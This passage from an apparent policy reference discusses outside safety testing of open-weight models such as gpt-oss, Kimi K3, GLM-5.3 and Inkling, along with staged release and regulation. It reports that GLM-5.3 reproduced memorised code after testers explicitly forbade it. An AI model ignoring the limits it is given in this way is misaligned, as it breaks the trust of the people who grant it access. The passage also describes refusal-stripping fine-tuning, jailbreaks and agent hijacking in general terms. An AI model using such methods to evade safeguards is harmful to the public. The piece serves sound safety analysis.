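OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either area. The company also considered how much the release would add to the models people could already download, and gave this more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little to intervene afterwards. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without significantly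 advancing the frontier, and say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparison between gpt-oss and other open-weight models was uneven. OpenAI had altered gpt-oss and given it a web browser, but had not done the same for most of the others. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the comparison erred on the side of caution.

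A more serious difficulty is that marginal risk depends on what other companies have just released. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI then cited their capabilities as a reason to think gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The same weights might have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier. If every developer reasons this way, a series of small steps can take open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to add much risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

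### What the outside reviewers saw and changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who researches AI hacking, to review its method. They received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR also received transcripts of answers from an altered version of o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR does not list the gpt-oss weights among the materials it initially received.

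METR was therefore reviewing a method, not testing a model independently. A reviewer can judge whether a test is likely to detect what it is meant to detect, but a tester with the weights can look for things the developer overlooked and discover that the developer ran a good test badly. SecureBio's role was in between, because it also ran its four biology tests on the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI. In a progress report, METR (2025) lists gpt-oss-120b among the models whose capabilities it evaluated itself, but that work was separate from the review. Wider public testing had to wait for the contest OpenAI announced on release day.

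OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and called six of its own urgent. The other reviewers made only five, too few to account for the remaining six urgent ones, so the two organisations must have counted differently. OpenAI also says it adopted nine of METR's recommendations, while METR counts eight.

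The most important changes were to ProtocolQA, a test about errors in published laboratory procedures. According to METR, o3 had outscored human experts on the other three biology tests, so the case for calling it less than "High" depended heavily on ProtocolQA. METR asked for more checks and for training material closer to the test. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated performance, corrected it and ran all the models again. It also trained gpt-oss on procedures containing deliberate mistakes. The resulting model still did worse than the experts, which is stronger evidence than the original design could have provided.

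OpenAI also stated its assumptions about the attacker and showed how much of the model's poor performance came from refusals. By METR's count, OpenAI did not adopt four of the six extra evaluations METR proposed, two of its seven suggestions for bringing out more of the model's ability, or the one safeguard it suggested.

It also left the threshold for "High" unclear. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them or explain its reasons. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not the judgement OpenAI drew from them.

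OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. Proposals had to concern catastrophic risk, improve or add tests, and be possible within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights, or what might happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker retrained the model. METR's example of such a case was a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the result, which others could misuse.

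Within these limits, the review improved OpenAI's estimate of the danger, but none of the changes it lists altered the model that people would download.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the draft and the published study because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. Because METR disclosed the agreement and the edit, readers know the comparison is missing, but they can't see exactly what changed in response to METR's concern about the thresholds.

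### What a developer can still do

If testers find that attackers can easily hijack agents built on the model, the developer can retrain the model before release, and everyone who downloads it will get the improved version. If they find a dangerous capability, the developer has to make that capability hard to recover or limit who gets the weights.

Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, which is called unlearning. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who introduce defences against tampering often claim the defences withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights. Examples and steps are different units, but the pattern is a good reason to have outsiders attack a safeguard before a release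 depends on it, because its designers may not have tried the attack that breaks it.

Delaying the release of a model's weights can help if someone uses the time, for instance if software makers repair weaknesses found with the model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 over cybersecurity risk. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, Z.ai then opened wider access and an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

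A developer can also give the weights only to approved users, or let researchers work with them on its own computers. Approved downloads still create copies the developer doesn't control, but far fewer of them. Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to keep more control:

- **Splitting the model:** part runs on the user's machine and part stays on the developer's servers. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part.
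- **Locking it to approved hardware:** the model runs only on certain secure machines, which many users and smaller developers would find impractical.
- **Encrypting it:** users could run the model only through a service that encrypts their inputs. Current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than leading language models.

None of these is a full open-weight release, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They could still serve as an intermediate stage while testing continues.

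If no remedy reduces the risk enough, the developer can keep the weights private. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing how widely each model is released on evidence of its safety and the context of its use, and restricting or withholding weights when there is a credible threat of misuse. Tse and colleagues propose a similar scale, from full release through restricted or staged release to suspension. They would grant full release only if the risk remained acceptable for modified versions others might make, including ones with refusals removed.

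Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests if, after testing, the developer makes a significant change to the training data, later training, the model's design, its tools or the method of release. Otherwise, the public may download a different checkpoint from the one testers approved.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, is the basis for UK AISI's estimate that filtering training data could work more than ten times as well as defences added later. The researchers removed material on biological threats from the data before training their models, then tried to teach the models that material.

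Casper, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues write that models trained this way resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Other defences survived several hundred steps, but outsiders ran those attacks, while the researchers who built the filtered models tested their own work. The difference may shrink when more outsiders attack filtered models.

Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker would also need suitable training material, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would hinder them. Filtering therefore looks better than the alternatives, but nobody has shown that it would stop a determined group with expert help.

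Filtering also can't stop someone from giving the model the missing information. In *Deep Ignorance*, a model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a relevant text. An agent with web access might find such a text itself. Human novices search less well than experts, and a filtered model may have the same weakness, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

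The success of data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but not the same reduction in biology data. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability.

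This is weak evidence against thorough filtering. A model can learn a lot from half of a large collection, and the two models may have differed in other ways. Other studies suggest filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. Casper and colleagues report less success with narrow topics and general tendencies such as toxicity.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Fixing the model takes much more if testing shows that the filter missed something. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from huge amounts of text, and developers have no reliable way to delete it later. They would have to filter the data again, repeat the pretraining and safety training, and rerun the tests. A developer that has already announced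 a release date has a strong reason to decide that the finding isn't serious enough to justify repeating this work.

OpenAI's 14-day limit shows how late outside review can come. A reviewer who concluded that gpt-oss needed new pretraining could hardly have recommended it within the rules. Outsiders could have more influence if they examined the data filter before the main training run and attacked small trial models built from the same data. These trials could reveal an obvious failure while it was still cheap to fix, but they would not be conclusive. Casper and colleagues say larger models may need more extensive filtering.

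Developers could instead store dangerous capabilities in separate parts of the model during pretraining and leave those parts out of the public release. Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown this only on a small scale. If it worked for large models, a developer could respond to a problem found late in testing without retraining the model from scratch.

### How little of this testing happens

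Most developers have published no comparable work. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights and checked 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The review assessed developers' evaluations rather than the models themselves, so a poor result means that a developer published little evidence about whether its model is dangerous.

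Developers also have no standard tampering test to adopt. Casper and colleagues describe two recent toolkits but say neither covers the full range of attacks. They warn that without common tests, developers could miss real dangers or add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. A standard test would make results easier to compare, but outside testers would still need freedom to try attacks the developer had not prepared for.

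Few outsiders can do this work. A serious tampering test of a large model requires computing power and people who can train models, and a biological test also requires biology specialists. The developer has to trust the testers with unpublished weights or provide machines on which they can alter the model. It therefore chooses who gets access and for how long, and the testers may want to be invited back. METR disclosed the conditions it worked under, but another reviewer might accept the same conditions without disclosing them.

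More testing time would not remove all the uncertainty. Zhang reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still could not confidently rule out that it might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Opus 4.6 is a closed model, Anthropic could keep monitoring it after release. Open-weight developers cannot do this, so Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones with the same abilities.

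### What the European Union requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning severe harms that could spread widely. An accompanying voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. Developers who publish a model under an open licence must still meet these requirements. Tse and colleagues list evaluation, adversarial testing, reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity among the requirements for openly licensed models with systemic risk.

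The Code also asks companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before it goes on the EU market, in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for evaluators early and found no qualified ones. The second exemption could matter because few outsiders can carry out a tampering test.

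Someone who modifies a published model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could cover a company like METR's hypothetical biology start-up. The rule is unlikely to influence a person who anonymously uploads a version with the refusals removed, so the original developer still needs to consider what such a person could make when testing the model.

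## Testing through an API before the weights are published

In a staged release, a developer lets outsiders use a finished model before anyone can download it. The developer might give access first to selected testers, then to paying customers through an API, and finally to everyone by publishing the weights. Until that last step, the developer holds every copy. Many more people can take part than in a full-access test, but most of them can only send requests and read the answers.

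### What each stage can show

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes a staged release in which companies that defend computer systems get access first, so that they can use the model to find weaknesses and then repair them. Anthropic gave defenders access first when it released Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, in April 2026. Its chosen partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

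Before the weights are published, the public can use the model through an API while the developer monitors that use. This may be the developer's only chance to see how people try to misuse the model, because it can't monitor downloaded copies.

Thinking Machines would also let vetted users fine-tune the model on the provider's computers. These users could change the model's behaviour without receiving its weights, and the provider could monitor them and cut off their access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend the idea. But the idea does address a weakness of API testing, because testers allowed to train away the model's refusals could carry out part of a tampering test without getting a copy they could leak. Thinking Machines would also let a few vetted researchers examine the model's internal workings.

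Ordinary API access is enough to find many flaws that harm users. A tester who has not seen the weights can show that an agent obeys instructions planted in a web page, and the developer can still retrain the model before release.

When testers report a jailbreak at this stage, the developer can make it look fixed by adding a filter to its service, but the same prompt will still work on a downloaded copy that someone runs without the filter. Testers therefore need to know whether the developer changed the model or only the service.

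An API test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a refusal or filter may have hidden the capability.

### Two releases in the summer of 2026

Moonshot and Z.ai each offered a strong new model as a service before publishing its weights. The companies waited similar lengths of time, but outsiders learned very different things during each wait.

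| | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|
| Service opened | 16 July | 14 August |
| Weights published | Around 27 July | Around 28 August |
| Testers before the weights came out | UK AISI and CAISI | Security partners that Z.ai selected |
| Results published by then | The institutes' preliminary assessment of its hacking ability, on 23 July | Z.ai's own scores, and a count of flaws found in other companies' software |
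| Later independent tests | Mindgard's jailbreak | CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular |

#### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment seven days after Kimi K3's launch and four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. That was quicker than for GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, which CAISI finished assessing 22 days after its weights came out.

The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to attack the simulated corporate network or write exploits. They measured its skill at writing exploits with ExploitBench, which scores a model on how far it gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. Kimi K3 never managed to run code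 of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

The results can support either publishing or withholding the weights. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models, and four publicly available closed models had already completed the simulated network attack. But those four run on their providers' servers, where the provider can block an attacker. Kimi K3 was a clear advance over the models people could already download, and got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2 in the network attack.

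Moonshot had few useful options in the four days that remained. It could have filtered out hacking requests on its own service. Training the model to refuse such requests and then testing the result would probably have taken longer, and people could have removed the refusals anyway. Because the hacking skill was in the weights, Moonshot would have had to postpone the release to keep it from attackers.

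Moonshot published the weights as promised, with a 47-page technical report, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Data Points*. The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August but don't mention a response from Moonshot or a repeat of the tests on the published weights, so it is unclear whether Moonshot strengthened any safeguards before the release.

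The API also limited what the institutes could learn. They ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. The assessment doesn't cover agent hijacking or biology, both of which CAISI had tested in GLM-5.2 once it could run the weights itself.

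#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave safety as its reason for waiting. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for a delay before. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not impartial about the company, but Wagner's claim is narrow and nothing in the earlier cases contradicts it.

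Z.ai was concerned about the model's hacking ability, which it said had grown faster than expected during training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. The company built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from this later training, which it could have done differently.

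Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score but well below the 78% of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5, by 84.5% to 83.8%. Nobody had independently verified these figures when Z.ai announced them. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with those of the two institutes, which makes the GLM-5.3 score easier to believe, unless Z.ai copied the institutes' scores.

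Accounts differ on who could use the model before its weights were published. Tse and colleagues describe security partners getting access before API customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model was already on sale at launch, through Z.ai's API and through coding subscriptions from $18 a month. Both accounts could be true if the partners had an earlier or less restricted version. But if ordinary customers had access from the first day, delaying the weights kept the model's skills only from people who wanted a private copy.

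Tse and colleagues' claim that Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights is also uncertain. The only source they cite is a Z.ai post from 14 August, two weeks before the weights appeared, so it can only be evidence of what the company planned. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai and may know more, but they don't give any results.

Z.ai also published a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the main one. People had been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models. Until Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own, outsiders could test it but could not be sure which developer to report flaws to. This makes an anonymous preview a poor way to collect flaws, though the developer may learn a lot from it about how people use the model.

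### What Z.ai's partners tested

According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), Z.ai worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The article describes their work as intensive red-teaming, but the published results are about bugs in other people's software. The partners searched for these bugs with Z.ai's system and confirmed 2,436 in 269 projects.

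This work is valuable and shows that the system could find real vulnerabilities, but not whether an attacker could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Z.ai's partners may have tested the safeguards too, but the company has not published any results from such tests.

The bug hunt also raises doubts about whether two weeks was long enough. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the vulnerabilities when it announced the model. The rest were under embargo while it notified the affected projects. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's sample typically took more than three months to fix a reported flaw, so many of these bugs were probably still open when the weights came out. Anyone who downloaded the model could then look for the same bugs. To give defenders a head start, the delay would have had to last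 until most of the serious bugs had patches.

It is just as hard to tell what Z.ai changed in the model. Baptista and Chen list three protections that Z.ai said it had added by 14 August: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It could enforce that restriction on its own service, but Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or modified the published weights.

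Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), which accompanies the weights, contains capability scores and instructions for running the model, but no results from the safety evaluation, no refusal rates and no list of changes. The hacking scores are the same as those Z.ai announced two weeks earlier. Either the model changed very little or Z.ai did not repeat the tests on the final version, and readers can't tell which from the card.

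GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that under GLM-5.3's new licence, some companies that sell access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue is above a certain level. This review could help, because hosting companies can add filters. Kimi K3's licence similarly requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot, though apparently for commercial reasons. Neither licence would deter a criminal. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that people had used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

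### What outsiders found once the weights were out

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems.

Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison needs some caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like GLM-5.3, and Claude's safeguards include filters outside the model.

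The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes similar results in an October report by another company, the AI security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other open-weight model the firm had tested, and refused none of the offensive tasks.

If simple techniques were enough, testers could probably have discovered the weakness during the two-week delay. Z.ai's partners may never have looked for it, or they may have found it and Z.ai released the weights anyway because anyone who had them could remove the refusals. However, companies that host the model may still rely on those refusals.

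Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory after testers had explicitly told it not to. This matters to ordinary users because anyone who gives an agent access to a company's systems needs it to stay within the limits it is given. A test that only checks whether the agent finished the job would miss the problem. Testers could have found this flaw through the API, and Z.ai could have tried to train it out before anyone downloaded the model.

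### Outside testing of Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling and assigned each a subject. Scale AI looked for answers that broke the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how Inkling treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to bring out knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The tests covered a wider range of subjects than the institutes' tests of Kimi K3, and included harm to the model's own users.

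Thinking Machines reported that the testers did not find abilities that would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models or, where they tested safeguards, find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. The company also did its own tests on Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small with their refusals removed, and reached a similar conclusion. It published the weights of both models.

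Thinking Machines gives these conclusions without scores or numbers of attempts and does not say whether they led to any changes. It is also unclear how much of the outside testing covered Inkling-Small, because the company mentions early access only to Inkling but applies the conclusion about safeguards to both models.

The comparison with existing models makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who can't get help from Inkling can download a rival. But it sets a low standard for safeguards. The jailbreak posted for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a model could be no weaker than its rivals and still offer almost no resistance. The comparison is hardly relevant to flaws that harm users, because a bad answer from Inkling is no safer for a person in distress if another model would have answered just as badly.

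### The release zones proposed by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues offer developers a way to decide how far to open a model. Their framework appeared after GLM-5.3's release, and Z.ai, as a co-author, has an interest in rules that its own releases can meet. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified to remove refusals or cause harm. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring.
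- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, or offer it through an API while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** The model has crossed a limit for unacceptable harm in an area such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

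The limits are in a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. To decide whether a model has crossed one, developers consider where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The limits are stricter for open-weight models because publication gives every possible attacker access at once. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh these factors together, without a separate test for each, which leaves much to the judgement of a company that wants to publish.

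If a risk assessment includes society's defences, a model can become safer to release without changing, as software makers fix the bugs it can find. Thinking Machines makes the same argument for holding a model back temporarily.

The framework is least clear about how a yellow model becomes downloadable. Staged access reduces risk because the developer controls the model, and Tse and colleagues say these controls lapse once the weights are public. The safest reading is that a model must qualify as green before the last stage, but they never state this as a rule. They also present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release without saying which zone it was in when Z.ai published it.

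They also recommend the most intensive testing, including a third-party audit, for open-weight models that outperform the best closed ones. According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 outperformed them at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. Z.ai does not mention an audit in the model card.

### What a useful testing period requires

Two weeks can be enough to find a weak safeguard, but is rarely enough to retrain the model and test it again. A developer could therefore schedule the release of the weights a set number of days after the testers' report, instead of after the API launch. Moonshot nominally had a gap of eleven days, but had four days to respond to the institutes.

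Longer delays also have drawbacks. Thinking Machines points out that the stages must move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant, and open-weight models have been improving fast. The best ExploitBench score among them rose from 24% for a model released in June to 32% in July and 54% in August. If a company holds back its weights for four months, a competitor may publish a stronger model in the meantime. The delay would then have protected people for only part of that time, and small security teams would have gone without a tool they could run themselves.

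More time also helps less if testers can only use the public API. They need a version without the service's filters, so that they can see what the weights do alone, and some need permission to fine-tune it. The developer should tell them exactly which checkpoint they are testing. It can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do, so that anyone who later downloads the weights can confirm that they match the tested version. Without a checksum, the developer could replace the model before release without outsiders knowing.

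Testers have to publish their findings before the developer releases the weights. UK AISI and CAISI showed that testers can publish a useful warning within a week without explaining how to repeat an attack. Companies thinking of building on Kimi K3 knew before they could download it that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, while companies waiting for GLM-5.3 had only Z.ai's statement that it was strengthening the safeguards. A developer that chooses its testers should let them publish independently, together with a list of what the developer did and did not change.

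Testing can affect the release only if some result would stop it, and the developer has to name that result in advance. Z.ai announced how long it would wait but did not name any finding that would make it wait longer. Thinking Machines says that it plans to publish its stop conditions, but that it has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. The red zone comes closest to a stop condition, but a developer still has to turn it into a measurement. For instance, it could promise to keep the weights private if testers who had removed the refusals completed a simulated network attack in more than a stated share of attempts. The weights would then stay private until the model or the defences had changed enough to bring the risk down.

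## Whether testing is worth more before or after release

Many more people can test a model after release, but only a fix made before release reaches every copy. This trade-off became part of a public argument in July 2026, when much of the American technology industry asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models and Anthropic declined to join.

### The industry letter

On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed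 over the following weekend, although both mostly offer closed models. In early August, Willison counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Most of the letter is about competition and cost, but the signatories also claim that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams". This could mean that companies can use an open model to find and patch holes in other software, which does not depend on recalling the weights, or that outsiders can find flaws in the model itself. In the second case, the repair has to reach the copies already released. The signatories do not explain how it would, though they concede that developers cannot control released weights.

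Arguments for testing after release rely heavily on the history of open-source software, whose users benefit when strangers find bugs. The comparison works well for flaws that harm the model's users, but badly when the person running a copy of the model is the one who intends harm.

The signatories have a stronger case when a problem can be fixed without changing the weights. The Linux Foundation, a signatory that hosts many open-source projects, points out in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that an agent includes a model, a harness (the software through which it reads and acts), and guardrails that limit what it may do. Companies can patch the harness and guardrails long after the weights are released.

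Open weights also let researchers learn things that help with other models. Thinking Machines argues that researchers understand how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. It also mentions that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that companies regularly retire their closed models, which stops researchers from repeating earlier work on them. On this view, testing after release is worthwhile even if nobody repairs the tested model.

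### Anthropic's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control. But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

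His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while protecting the public would take years even if everything went well. Thousands of people testing the model after its release would not make vaccines arrive much sooner.

Amodei therefore wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says the testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it is at risk too.

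Anthropic sells closed models, so it could gain from rules that slow its open-weight competitors. But people with the opposite interest give similar advice about timing. In a framework co-written with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues advise open-weight developers to concentrate on measures that take effect before release or that keep working afterwards without the developer. If a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the only response they can suggest is action by the wider ecosystem.

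Amodei also wants testing before release to determine whether open models favour attackers or defenders. Testers can measure what a model helps someone do, but not how fast companies patch their software or how fast factories can make vaccines, which also affect the balance.

### What a release adds to existing risk

Showing that a model gives dangerous help doesn't show that releasing it adds risk, because people may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search.

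Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk of open models. An analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then establishes how much risk exists without open models and what defences are already in place. Only then should the analyst look for evidence of additional risk, assess how easily people could defend against it, and state what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They conclude only that these studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the dangers were small.

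In one of their two examples, automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged that open models added little risk, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. In the other, sexual images of people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk. Users could fine-tune image models to depict a particular person, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. Better safeguards on later models would not stop people from misusing the old ones.

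The conclusion about hacking dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model for it. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have since far outperformed earlier open-weight models at hacking, so the conclusion is a poor guide to either.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already download, affects how much the choice between early and late testing matters, but doesn't by itself favour either. Missing a dangerous capability before release does little extra harm if the model adds almost nothing to existing ones, but could do great harm if it goes well beyond them.

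In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the comparison keeps changing and that developers apply it under internal rules, without outside oversight. They want shared standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers should not justify a risky publication on the grounds that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that it adds only a little to existing work. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their rule is a good way to stop many small steps from adding up to a large one. It is less convincing for a single model that duplicates one people already have, because withholding the duplicate protects almost nobody.

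### A simple model of the choice

The signatories and Amodei disagree partly because they have different flaws in mind. The simple model below is this reference's own and does not come from any of the works discussed here. It estimates how much harm outside testing prevents, depending on when it happens:

Value before release = d1 × a × e × H

Value after release = d2 × (s × u × r × H + K − P)

- **H** is the total harm the flaw would cause if nobody dealt with it. For a dangerous capability, this should be only the harm that the release adds.
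- **d1** and **d2** are the chances that testers discover the flaw before and after release.
- **a** is the chance that the developer acts on what testers find before release.
- **e** is the share of the harm that this action removes.
- **s** is the share of the harm that comes from copies whose holders want the fix.
- **u** is uptake, the share of those holders who install it.
- **r** is the share of the harm that is still to come when they do.
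- **K** is the gain to later models and other defences from knowing about the flaw.
- **P** is the harm from publicity, when attackers learn about the flaw from the report.

The following numbers are invented only to show how the formulas behave. Testers have a 30% chance of finding the flaw before release and an 80% chance afterwards, when many more people are looking. The developer acts on 70% of early findings. Half of the holders who want a fix install it, and 80% of the harm is still ahead when they do. K and P are zero for now.

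| | User-harming flaw | Jailbreak | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm an early fix removes (e) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Harm from copies whose holders want the fix (s) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value before release | 0.168H | 0.021H | 0.168H |
| Value after release | 0.288H | 0.016H | 0.016H |

For the user-harming flaw, early testing prevents 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168, or about 17% of the harm. Later testing prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.288, or about 29%, because more people find the flaw and most of the people it harms would want to be rid of it.

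The value of e is low for a jailbreak because people can strip the refusals from their own copies, and high for a dangerous capability because the developer can still filter the training data or keep the weights private. For a dangerous capability, testing after release is worth more only if K − P is greater than 0.19H, so what others learn from the finding must prevent harm equal to nearly a fifth of all the harm the capability would cause.

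The formulas include only harm prevented. If the developer withholds the weights because of a dangerous capability, the public also loses every harmless use of the model, and the signatories of the industry letter would want that loss included. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own framework.

### Which inputs decide the ranking

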